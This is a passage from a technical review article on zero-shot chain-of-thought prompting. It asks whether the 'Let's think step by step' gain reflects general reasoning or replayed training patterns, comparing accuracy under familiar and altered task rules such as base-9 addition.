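# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting: how its effect on accuracy differs between familiar and altered task rules

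## What the step-by-step prompt is and how its effect is compared across task rules

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting (0-CoT), or the step-by-step prompt, gets a large language model to write out its reasoning before it answers a question. The user adds a general instruction, most often "Let's think step by step", and supplies no worked examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* and found that it could raise accuracy, in one case from 17.7% to 78.7% for an OpenAI model on a set of arithmetic word problems. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried the same instruction on tasks whose usual rules they had changed, such as addition in base 9, and found that its effect varied between tasks and between models.

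Comparing the effect of the step-by-step instruction across task rules can help show what the instruction does. If it triggers general reasoning, it should help under any rule the model understands, but if it mostly elicits solutions that were common in the training text, it should help less when the rules are unusual. Distinguishing these explanations requires some care in choosing what to measure.

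### Models, prompts and written reasoning

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. To produce an answer, it selects a token, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text. The prompt is the text that the user supplies at the start.

A few-shot prompt shows the model several solved examples before the real question, such as three sums with their answers before a fourth sum without one. A zero-shot prompt has only the question and perhaps an instruction.

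A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes between the question and the answer. The technique began with few-shot prompts. Kojima and colleagues recount that Jason Wei and colleagues replaced the bare answers in the examples with worked solutions, and the model then produced a worked solution of its own. Someone has to write new examples for every new kind of task, however. A general instruction to reason step by step needs no examples, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that it often improves accuracy by less than a prompt written by hand for the task.

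Why should writing anything down change the answer? The model's internal settings stay the same. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the reasoning as ordinary next-word prediction, set off by the added phrase. But each new word depends on all the text before it, so the steps change what the final answer depends on. With a direct answer, the model estimates

P(answer | question),

the probability of each answer given the question alone. After a chain of thought, it estimates

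P(answer | question, steps).

If the text already contains "4 + 7 = 11, write 1 and carry 1", then "71" is a likely continuation for the sum 14 + 57. Wrong steps can make a wrong answer just as likely. The formula does not show where the steps come from or how reliable they are, and explanations of the prompt differ on both points.

### The two-stage procedure

Kojima and colleagues called the model twice for each question. In one of their simpler problems, Sandy grows 6 carrots, Sam grows 3, and the question is how many they grow in total.

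1. The first call sends the question, the letter "A" and a colon to open the answer, and then the trigger sentence "Let's think step by step." The model continues from there. In this case it restated the two quantities and added them to make 9.
2. The second call sends all of that text back, including the reasoning that the model has just written, and appends "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence with a number, and a short program reads the number off.

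The second call extracts the answer, because free-form reasoning has no fixed place for its conclusion. A few-shot prompt doesn't need this step, since its examples show the answer format. The closing phrase depends on the type of question. The plain version is "Therefore, the answer is", and the multiple-choice version is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The program that reads the result is crude and records "probably 375 and 376" as 375.

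For the direct answer, Kojima and colleagues placed "The answer (arabic numerals) is" immediately after the question. Both conditions therefore end with nearly the same phrase and differ mainly in whether reasoning comes before it. In both, they had the model select the most probable token at each step, which removes chance variation between runs.

Wu and colleagues used a single call. Their addition prompt gives the number base and the sum, followed by an instruction to end the response with the result in a marked box. Only the step-by-step version includes "Let's think step by step", placed before that instruction. A single call is simpler to run, but a model given the direct version can still write out its working.

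### Default and altered rules

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f_w that maps an input x to an output y under a set of conditions w. For addition, f is the operation of adding, x is a pair of numbers, and w includes the number base. The default conditions are those behind most instances of the task in written text, such as base 10. An altered version of the task keeps f but changes w, for example to base 9. Wu and colleagues call the altered conditions counterfactual, by which they mean only that these conditions are less common than the default. They do not claim that base 9 is missing from the training text.

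The sum 14 + 57 shows the difference. In base 10, 4 + 7 is eleven, which is one ten and one left over, so one writes 1 and carries 1. The next column gives 1 + 5 + 1 = 7, and the answer is 71. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and its second column counts nines. There, eleven is one nine and two left over, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The next column again gives 7, and the answer is 72. In the notation above,

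f_base 10 (14, 57) = 71 and f_base 9 (14, 57) = 72.

Column addition works the same way in both cases except for the value at which a column carries, so a model that has learned the general procedure should need to adjust only that value.

Some sums, such as 12 + 13 = 25, have the same answer in base 9 and base 10, so a model that ignored the instruction to use base 9 would still get them right. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only altered-base sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. As a result, every base-9 sum in their test involves a carry, whereas some of the base-10 sums, which they drew separately, do not. They also concede that equal difficulty may be impossible to guarantee, since base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average, so a small difference in accuracy between bases should not carry much weight.

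*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) still uses this design. It compares base 7 with base 10 and states in the prompt that base-7 digits run from 0 to 6. It marks 11 as wrong when the correct answer is 14, which is decimal 11 written in base 7.

A model may also fail an altered task because it has not understood the altered rule. To detect this, Wu and colleagues add a comprehension check, a much simpler question about the same rule. In base 9, the check might ask which number follows 18. The answer is 20, because 8 is the highest digit and adding 1 causes a carry. A model still working in base 10 would answer 19. Half of the 200 check questions for each base require a carry like this. The other half use numbers that end in 0, which need no carry, to detect models that carry when they shouldn't. A model that passes the check but fails at 14 + 57 has understood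 what base 9 is but made a mistake in applying it.

The check does not rule out every other cause of failure, because altering a rule can also add an extra task. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, studied letter puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet, in which the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar order. OpenAI's GPT-4 did worse than people, but a version that could write and run code, and used it to locate the letters, did about as well as people. Webb and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was counting rather than analogy. This is plausible, but they told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning, so the written steps may account for part of the improvement. Either way, low accuracy under an altered rule is weak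 evidence that a model cannot reason.

### The four accuracies

Measuring how the prompt's effect depends on the rules requires four accuracies for the same model and task. Let D be the accuracy of direct answers and S the accuracy with the step-by-step prompt, both under default rules. Let D′ and S′ be the corresponding accuracies under altered rules.

The gain is the difference that the prompt makes, in percentage points:

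default gain = S − D
altered-rule gain = S′ − D′

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, define the gain in the same way and show that its size depends on whether the evaluator only asks for a direct answer or forces one. The gain can also be negative. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report that written reasoning raised one small model's mean accuracy across 25 tasks from 46% to 69%, but that models do worse with it on some tasks.

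The rule gap is the accuracy that a model loses when the rules change and the prompt stays the same. It is D − D′ for direct answers and S − S′ with the step-by-step prompt. Subtracting one gap from the other and regrouping the terms gives the change that the prompt makes to the gap:

(S − S′) − (D − D′) = (S − D) − (S′ − D′)

The right-hand side is the default gain minus the altered-rule gain. The gap therefore shrinks exactly when the altered-rule gain is the larger of the two, grows when the default gain is larger, and stays put when they are equal. (The gap carries a sign here. If a model happens to do better under the altered rule, its gap is negative, and "shrinks" means that it moves further down.)

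A prompt can therefore help under both sets of rules and still widen the gap, if it helps more under the default rules. One example is a programming task in Wu and colleagues, in which the model reads a short program and states what it prints. The program is either in ordinary Python, which numbers the items of a list from 0, or in an invented variant that numbers them from 1. GPT-4 scored as follows.

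| GPT-4, % correct | Default rules | Altered rules | Rule gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.4 | 18.6 | 39.8 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 73.5 | 24.8 | 48.7 |
| Change, in points | +15.1 | +6.2 | +8.9 |

The prompt improves accuracy under altered rules, but it also makes the model more dependent on familiar ones, as measured by the gap between the two scores. Neither result is enough alone to describe the prompt's effect. The gains are also small, amounting to 17 and 7 additional correct answers on 113 test cases. GPT-4's score on the comprehension check rose from 78.1% to 90.9% with the prompt, so part of the altered-rule gain may come from understanding the rule better rather than applying it better.

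The rule gap can also narrow without the prompt improving accuracy under either rule. On a logic task in the same study, the prompt lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, by 13.6 points with ordinary premises and by 1.2 points with premises that contradict common sense, so the gap narrowed by 12.4 points.

Gains from step-by-step prompting can also be uneven when no rule has been altered. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked four models to predict the results of published policy studies. A prompt to think step by step, which also told the models to list causes and confounding factors, added 26.7 points to accuracy when the result was what most people would expect and 13.8 points when it was counterintuitive. As in the programming result, written reasoning helped on both kinds of case, but more when the answer was the expected one. With only 40 cases, this evidence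 is suggestive at best.

Most of what follows compares the default gain with the altered-rule gain, but high default accuracy limits how large the default gain can be. A model that already answers 98% of base-10 sums correctly can gain at most 2 percentage points there, however good its reasoning, while its base-9 score may have room to rise much more.

Three explanations of how the prompt works predict different accuracy gains under default and altered rules. If the prompt draws out a general ability to reason, the altered-rule gain should be about as large as the default gain wherever the model understands the rule and both scores have room to rise. If the prompt leads the model to repeat patterns learned in training, the gain should be clear under default rules and close to zero or negative under altered ones. If the written steps are real computation, but prone to error and biased toward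 the familiar, the altered-rule gain should be positive where the steps are few and easy. As errors build up or the model reverts to the familiar rule, that gain should shrink or turn negative sooner than the default gain does.

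## The view that the prompt draws out a general ability to reason

On this view, training gives a large language model a general ability to work through problems, but the model rarely uses it when a question calls for an immediate answer. The step-by-step prompt gets the model to use it. Kojima and colleagues proposed this view when they introduced the prompt, and their main argument was that the same sentence raised accuracy on problems that have little in common.

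### Gains across unlike tasks

Kojima and colleagues used 12 datasets of arithmetic, commonsense questions, symbol manipulation and other logical puzzles. They tested 17 models, ranging from 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Most of their results come from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Text-davinci-002 scored as follows.

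| Dataset | Task | Direct answer, % | Step-by-step prompt, % | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Word problems with several calculations | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 |
| GSM8K | Harder school word problems | 10.4 | 40.7 | +30.3 |
| AQUA-RAT | Multiple-choice mathematics | 22.4 | 33.5 | +11.1 |
| SVAMP | Varied word problems | 58.8 | 62.1 | +3.3 |
| SingleEq | Simple word problems | 74.6 | 78.0 | +3.4 |
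| AddSub | Simple word problems | 72.2 | 69.6 | −2.6 |
| Last letters | Join the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 | +57.4 |
| Coin flip | Track a coin through four possible flips | 12.8 | 91.4 | +78.6 |
| Shuffled objects | Track three objects through swaps | 31.3 | 52.4 | +21.1 |
| Date understanding | Work out a date from clues | 49.3 | 67.5 | +18.2 |
| StrategyQA | Questions with unstated steps | 12.7 | 54.8 | +42.1 |
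| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 68.8 | 64.6 | −4.2 |

The large gains mostly occur where a solver has to carry a result from one step into the next. SingleEq and AddSub do not require this, and their scores hardly moved. Kojima and colleagues say they expected as much, since a one-step problem gives multi-step reasoning nothing to do. (They count SVAMP among the successes, although its gain is no larger than the one on SingleEq, which they call a tie.)

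Two of the largest gains, on StrategyQA and the coin task, are overstated. Both tasks ask yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%, and a plainer answer phrase raised the direct-prompting scores to about 54%. Compared with those scores, the gain on StrategyQA disappears and the gain on the coin task is smaller but still large.

The last-letter task is probably the best evidence in the table. For Ada, Brian, Carla and David, the answer is "anad". The model almost never produced the correct answer directly, but it got more than half of them right when it worked through the names. It is very unlikely to have stored the answers, because Kojima and colleagues drew the names at random and the model's training data ended in June 2021, before Wei and colleagues published the task in 2022.

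CommonsenseQA is harder to reconcile with this view because the prompt lowered accuracy there. Kojima and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and found much of it sensible even where the answer was wrong. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it chose "house" over the expected "child's room". Kojima and colleagues conclude that the prompt does bring out better commonsense reasoning, which the scores don't reflect. They may be right about some questions, but the view would be hard to test if a lower score also counted in its favor.

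The arithmetic result does not depend on one company's training methods. The prompt also raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

### Wording, examples and model size

The gain in accuracy depends on what the added sentence says. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith. The nine that encourage reasoning scored between 45.7% ("The answer is after the proof.") and 78.7% ("Let's think step by step."). Three irrelevant ones, including "Abrakadabra!", scored between 13.1% and 17.5%, no better than asking for a direct answer. Four misleading ones scored between 9.3% and 18.8%. One of these, "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer", is a poor test because a model that reasoned well and followed the instruction would also score badly.

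The differences in accuracy among the encouraging sentences are harder to reconcile with a general ability. "Let's think" reached only 57.5%, about 21 points below the full sentence, while the single word "First," reached 77.3% without mentioning thought. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the opening leads the model to set out separate steps. This is compatible with a general ability that works only through written steps, but it would also make sense if "First," resembled the way worked solutions begin in the training text.

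The comparison with few-shot prompts helps to rule out the explanation that the model could already solve the problems and only needed to learn what kind of answer to give. Examples that give only the answer show it that, but eight of them raised MultiArith accuracy only to 33.8%, and two did just as well. With the step-by-step prompt and no examples, accuracy reached 78.7%. It was higher still, at 93.0%, with eight examples that included worked solutions. The order was the same on GSM8K, where accuracy was 15.6% with answer-only examples, 40.7% with the step-by-step prompt and 48.7% with worked examples.

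However, worked examples have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues put worked commonsense questions before the MultiArith problems, accuracy was only 27.0%. The general instruction does not have to be matched to the task, and they take its versatility as a sign that it draws on an ability broader than skill at one task.

The step-by-step prompt helped large models more than small ones, which gained little. On MultiArith and GSM8K, accuracy on direct answers stayed almost flat as the models grew, while accuracy with the prompt rose steeply among the largest ones. This fits the view reasonably well, since a prompt cannot draw out an ability that a model lacks.

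The threshold depends on more than size, though. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested two newer models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Written reasoning raised their GSM8K accuracy by 68.0 and 59.9 points, respectively. Kurtulush suggests that instruction training has lowered the size at which the gain appears. But developers now train such models to write out their reasoning, so the gains may come from that training and are weaker evidence of a latent ability that the prompt uncovers.

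Kojima and colleagues infer from the size and range of the gains that the models are "unlikely simply memorizing" and have instead acquired "a task-agnostic multi-step reasoning capability". They add that OpenAI's published account of its instruction data shows no special preparation for multi-step reasoning, but concede that the public knew little about the training data as a whole. The gains are good evidence that the models had not simply stored the answers, but much weaker evidence that they had not stored methods. A model that has read many worked word problems may have stored the method for each type, and would then do well on new problems of those types without any ability that extends beyond them.

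### Why written steps can add computing power

Later theoretical work gives the view a possible mechanism. It starts from the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token in the text, drawing on the tokens before it, and after the last layer the network outputs one new token. Each layer processes the tokens in parallel, so if every step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. When the model answers directly, this limit is the same for hard and easy questions.

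Suppose three balls are in a row, ordered red, green, blue. Swapping the first two gives green, red, blue, and then swapping the last two gives green, blue, red. To give the order after twenty swaps, a model that answers directly has to work it out within its layers. A model that writes down the order after each swap only has to apply the next swap to the last order it wrote, and this step doesn't get harder as the series gets longer. On the shuffled-objects task in the table, the score for direct answers was 31.3%, about what guessing among three objects would give.

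Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe the difference as one of effective depth. If L is the number of layers and T the number of tokens written before the answer, then

longest chain of computation, direct answer: L layers

longest chain of computation, after T written tokens: about L × T layers.

A network with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens runs about 3,200 layers in sequence. Each written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, so the text has to hold the intermediate results. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use this to explain an older experiment by Wei and colleagues. In that experiment, a model printed a row of dots as long as a solution would have been before it answered, and it did no better than when it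 answered directly.

The proofs make this precise using circuit complexity, which sorts problems by the circuits of logic gates that can solve them. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed and whose number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length. Some of these gates may take a majority vote. In the class NC¹, depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate takes at most two inputs. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists as open even whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

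Feng and colleagues study transformers that answer basic arithmetic problems directly, with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial limit on width (the length of the network's lists of numbers). Assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, they prove that for any such limits there is some expression length at which no transformer gets every answer right. The same holds for systems of linear equations. If the network may write out its working, five layers of constant width are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations. The theorems use arithmetic modulo a prime p, in which numbers start again at 0 after p − 1, to keep the set of possible values finite. They also let the precision of the network's internal numbers grow with the logarithm of the input length.

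How many steps are enough? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, answer this by input length. For an input of n tokens:

- With about log n written steps, a transformer gains very little, and they found no concrete problem on which so few steps would help.
- With about n steps, it can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that keeps track of one out of a fixed set of states. The order of the three balls is such a state.
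- With a number of steps polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In the constructions behind the last two results, a transformer outputs one token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer. These constructions need a somewhat idealized transformer. Its attention (the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens) is divided equally among only the best-matching tokens, and its normalization of internal numbers is slightly more flexible than usual.

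Li and colleagues prove a similar result for networks whose internal numbers have a fixed precision, as they do on real hardware. Each written token records the output of one logic gate, and the network looks up the earlier gate values it needs, so T tokens are enough to imitate a circuit of T gates. For these networks, the advantage of written steps does not depend on an unproved conjecture. Without written steps, they can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class like TC⁰ but without majority votes, and a long-established theorem shows that no circuit in AC⁰ can tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The coin-flip task, extended from four people to any number, is the same problem.

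In the newest paper, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that transformers can solve some problems in r(n)^(1+ε) steps that they cannot solve in r(n) steps. This holds for any positive ε and any step budget r(n) at least as large as the input length n, so even raising the budget from n to n^1.01 makes more problems solvable. This proof needs no unproved conjecture either, although it uses much the same idealized transformer as Merrill and Sabharwal.

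### How far the proofs bear on trained models

These proofs concern what a transformer could compute with suitably chosen parameters. They do not establish that training finds such parameters, or that the words "Let's think step by step" start the right computation. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the circuit to be imitated is built into the network, the prompt plays no part, and inputs of different lengths may need different networks. Feng and colleagues state that they do not explain how particular prompts trigger written reasoning, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the proofs to real trained models a central challenge for the field.

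Kurtulush calculated that a related impossibility theorem, by Chen, Peng and Wu, would apply to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only if the prompt had more than 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. Real test questions have a few hundred or a few thousand, so the theorem cannot explain why a model fails on them. At best, it points to a weakness that may appear in practice with much shorter prompts.

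Feng and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, linear equations and two other multi-step problems, with a million examples for each dataset. Three-layer networks trained on worked solutions reached almost perfect accuracy, while networks trained on only the questions and final answers mostly stayed below 60%, even with more layers.

Reading written steps back helps a network in itself, apart from any help that the steps give in training. Li and colleagues tested this by giving some networks the intermediate results as extra training targets, without letting them write those results down and read them back. The task was to combine rearrangements of five items, a longer version of the ball puzzle. Networks without written steps mostly stayed near 20%, the rate of guessing, and only those that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved the task well.

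But each of these networks learned a single task from very many examples, which is close to the opposite of a general ability. It is also uncertain how far they generalize beyond their training examples. Feng and colleagues trained a network on expressions with up to 15 operators and found that it still performed well on expressions with 16, 17 and 18, the longest they tried. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) notes that this is only a small increase in length.

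For general-purpose models, the most direct evidence comes from Kurtulush, who sorted test problems by the number of steps they need. Kurtulush registered the hypotheses in advance, but after seeing some results from one of the three models. On GSM8K, direct answers were limited to 32 tokens, which leaves little room for written working. Under this limit, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B fell from 54.2% on one-step problems to 18.0% on problems with four to six steps. With written reasoning, it fell only from 97.9% to 91.5%. The model's results were similar on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The theory would lead us to expect this pattern, although its theorems do not cover such short inputs.

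As Kurtulush acknowledges, the design cannot separate the effect of writing down intermediate results from the effect of having more computation, because a transformer can extend a serial calculation only by producing more tokens. This hardly matters for the present question, since the written steps help produce the answer in either case.

Kurtulush also repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers in the same problem templates. The gains persisted, at 65.4 points for each of the two smaller models and 59.8 for the larger one. If the models had been recalling solutions to particular problems, the gains should have shrunk. Kurtulush concludes that the effect comes from the architecture and not from retrieval, but the test doesn't establish this. The same methods solve both the original and the altered problems, so the models may have memorized those methods.

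### How general the ability is

Twelve datasets are a small sample. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a much larger one in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared written reasoning with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from written reasoning was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories together, average performance was 56.8 with written reasoning and 56.1 without it.

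Averages over published papers can mislead, because researchers choose which comparisons to run and report. Sprague and colleagues therefore ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, using prompts much like those of Kojima and colleagues. They found a similar pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH but little or no gain on questions about everyday knowledge, language understanding and reading comprehension.

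MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, allows a finer comparison because it mixes calculation with factual recall. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for up to 95% of the total gain. The split is crude, since it depends partly on what the model wrote, but a benefit spread evenly over all kinds of reasoning seems unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

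On the 13 datasets outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset still showed a statistically significant gain. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and a harder version of it, where mathematics explains most of the benefit. Ten models improved on StrategyQA and six on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries and similar puzzles. Both datasets were designed to require several steps. So the prompt can help with reasoning in ordinary language, but less often and usually by less than in mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

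Sprague and colleagues then asked which part of the work the written steps improve. For GSM8K, they had models write a plan for the solution as a short Python program. Then either the model answered directly from the plan, the model worked through the plan step by step, or a Python interpreter ran the program. Most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than from having one, and the interpreter usually did better still. On such problems, the written steps mainly help the model carry out a calculation and keep track of where it is, and help much less with working out what to calculate.

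Kurtulush found the same divide in newer models. Written reasoning raised scores by 53.9 to 68.0 points on GSM8K and MATH, but by only 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and a set of school science questions. Scores on the latter two were already high without it, up to 95% on the science questions, which left less room for improvement. On programming, written reasoning raised the larger Qwen model's score by 23.2 points but lowered the smaller one's by 28.7, a loss that Kurtulush does not explain.

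These results are evidence for an ability to carry out a chain of explicit operations, each using the result of the last. This is narrower than the "broad cognitive capabilities" that Kojima and colleagues wrote of, and the results count against the strong form of the view, in which one sentence draws out reasoning of every kind. The ability could still be general in the sense that matters for altered rules, if it works for any operation that the model understands.

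### What the view predicts when the rules change

Addition in base 9 is a chain of explicit operations, just like addition in base 10, so even this narrower ability should cover both. The prompt should therefore improve accuracy by about the same amount in each base, provided the scores leave room for it. If a model understands the altered rule, but the prompt clearly improves its accuracy under the familiar rule and has little or no effect under the altered one, that would be strong evidence against the view.

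The theoretical results allow for equal gains in accuracy under familiar and altered rules, but do not guarantee them. Feng and colleagues construct a separate network for each prime p, so their proof does not show that a network able to calculate under one rule can switch to another. Merrill and Sabharwal's result does imply that a single transformer could read a rule in its prompt and follow it, because the programs their result covers include ones that run other programs. Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary training produces such a transformer.

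Kojima and colleagues did not test altered rules. Some of their tasks were unusual and the last-letter items were new, but all 12 datasets used default rules, such as base-10 numbers, the usual calendar and two-sided coins. One would expect their accuracy gains from a model that can follow any procedure it understands, but also from one that has learned many familiar procedures and needs a cue to start writing one out.

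## The view that the prompt replays patterns learned in training

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, argue that telling a model to think step by step leads it to imitate reasoning texts from its training, and that its answer is correct when the problem is similar enough to the ones in those texts. They report no experiments, so their argument depends on its premises and on other researchers' tests.

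### The argument from similarity to training data

The argument has three premises.

1. A model learns by predicting the next token of existing text. Some of this text consists of worked solutions and explanations, so the model learns to produce text like them.
2. Phrases such as "step by step" often accompany worked solutions. Adding one to the question makes a similar solution the likely continuation, and each step that the model writes makes the next familiar step more likely.
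3. An imitated solution gives the right answer only as far as the new problem resembles the problems that the original solutions dealt with.

If all three hold, the gain should be largest on problems like those in the training data and shrink as problems become less like them. Shao and Cheng give the example of a model that adds three-digit numbers correctly by copying carrying steps it has seen. They expect it to fail in a radically different symbol system because it cannot work out the rules from first principles. But a person couldn't calculate in an unknown system either without being told its rules, and prompts that alter a rule normally state the new one.

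The first premise comes close to simply describing how initial training works. The second is doubtful if it means that the prompt calls up one or a few particular texts. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which training documents had most influenced the responses of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Their method approximates how much less likely a response would have been without a given document in the training data. They applied it to 5 million documents, using 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones that the models answered in written steps.

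For the factual questions, the answer often appeared among the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger). For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The documents that influenced the mathematical questions tended to demonstrate a method, in formulas or code, and a document that influenced one calculation of a slope usually influenced the others too. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures and were not retrieving solutions.

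This counts against the crudest form of the second premise, at least for simple problems that the models already solved reliably. It is compatible with a milder form, in which the prompt leads the model to retrieve a method it learned in training. Ruis and colleagues studied only methods shared between problems of the same type, so their results don't show whether a method learned in base 10 would still work in base 9.

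For the third premise, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, offer a mathematical argument. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The formula gives only an upper limit, so the error can grow with Δ but doesn't have to, and the limit would also hold for a model that reasoned perfectly. Since no error can exceed B, the limit is uninformative once Δ reaches one half. Zhao and colleagues prove separately that the chance of success falls exponentially as a problem contains more unfamiliar parts, but the proof assumes that each unfamiliar part multiplies that chance by a factor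 below one. Support for the third premise therefore has to come from experiments.

### The DataAlchemy experiments

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what a commercial model has read, so it is hard to say how unfamiliar a test problem is. Zhao and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training their own models on an artificial task, in a setting they call DataAlchemy. Each problem has a short string of letters and a list of operations to apply in order. The main experiments use two:

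- F1 moves every letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so APPL becomes NCCY.
- F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA.

For "APPL, F1, F2", the training text gives the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned (trained further) two existing language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data. The table gives the percentage of problems on which both the steps and the answer were right.

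| What is unfamiliar | Example: training → test | From scratch | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F1 F1 → F1 F1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The combination | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 → F2 F2 | 0.01 | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| One operation | F1 F1 → F1 F2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both operations | F1 F1 → F2 F2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors look like copying from training. One model had trained only on F1 followed by F2. When told to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC after the first operation, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because F1 moves each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and doing this twice restores the original letter.

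Zhao and colleagues trained a model to apply operation F1 and then F2, and tested it on the reverse order. It got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong, because it still applied F1 first and the order of these two operations does not affect the result. When they added an operation that reverses the string, for which the order does matter, models tested on an unseen order got neither the steps nor the answers right.

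The other tests changed the letters, the length or the format. Accuracy fell to zero when the test strings used letters absent from the training strings or familiar letters in new arrangements. Models trained only on four-letter strings solved no problems with two, three, five or six letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. To change the format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. With 5% noise, accuracy dropped from 100% to 32.3% for Llama and 10.0% for Qwen, and with 30% noise it was about 1% or less for both.

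The best support for the imitation view comes from varying the number of operations. After fine-tuning on problems with two operations, both models solved all new two-operation problems. On problems with three, Llama solved none and Qwen solved 0.26%. Neither model solved any problems with one operation, although these are easier. A model that carried out each operation with occasional mistakes should have done better on them. On one of these problems, a model wrote a longer chain than needed and ended with the wrong string.

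### Objections to the experiments

Two rows of the table are weak evidence about reasoning. A model trained only on F1 has never seen F2 in use, and F2 is an arbitrary label that the question doesn't explain, so no reasoner could know what it means. The model would fail a comprehension check like the one used for altered rules. The new combination is a fair test because the model has seen both operations in use, and there it fails almost completely.

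In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to tell us about large ones. The current version of the paper partly answers this, since models with up to 3 billion parameters failed in the same way, as did the two fine-tuned models. But the fine-tuning used about 3 million examples in one rigid format (24,000 steps of 128 examples each). Training this narrow may teach a model to follow the format whatever the question, in which case the failures would reflect the fine-tuning rather than what the model could do before it.

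Goedecke also argues that the task is mere computation, because the model never has to choose between approaches or backtrack after a mistake, and that people also reason badly outside their own field. Neither point matters much here, because adding in base 9 is also computation, and we can test the imitation view's claim about where the gain should appear without comparing models to people.

A more serious problem here is that Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with written steps but did not compare it with the accuracy of direct answers. Their results show that accuracy collapses on unfamiliar problems, but they do not show that the gain from writing out steps also collapses.

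Other researchers have found that small models can recombine what they have learned if their training is suitable. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained models on short or restricted chains of string operations. The models then solved longer and new combinations, whereas models trained without written steps did not. The written text had to keep track of the current state of the problem for this to work. They also prove that, for a task with T steps,

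error on the whole task ≤ c × (error on step 1 + … + error on step T),

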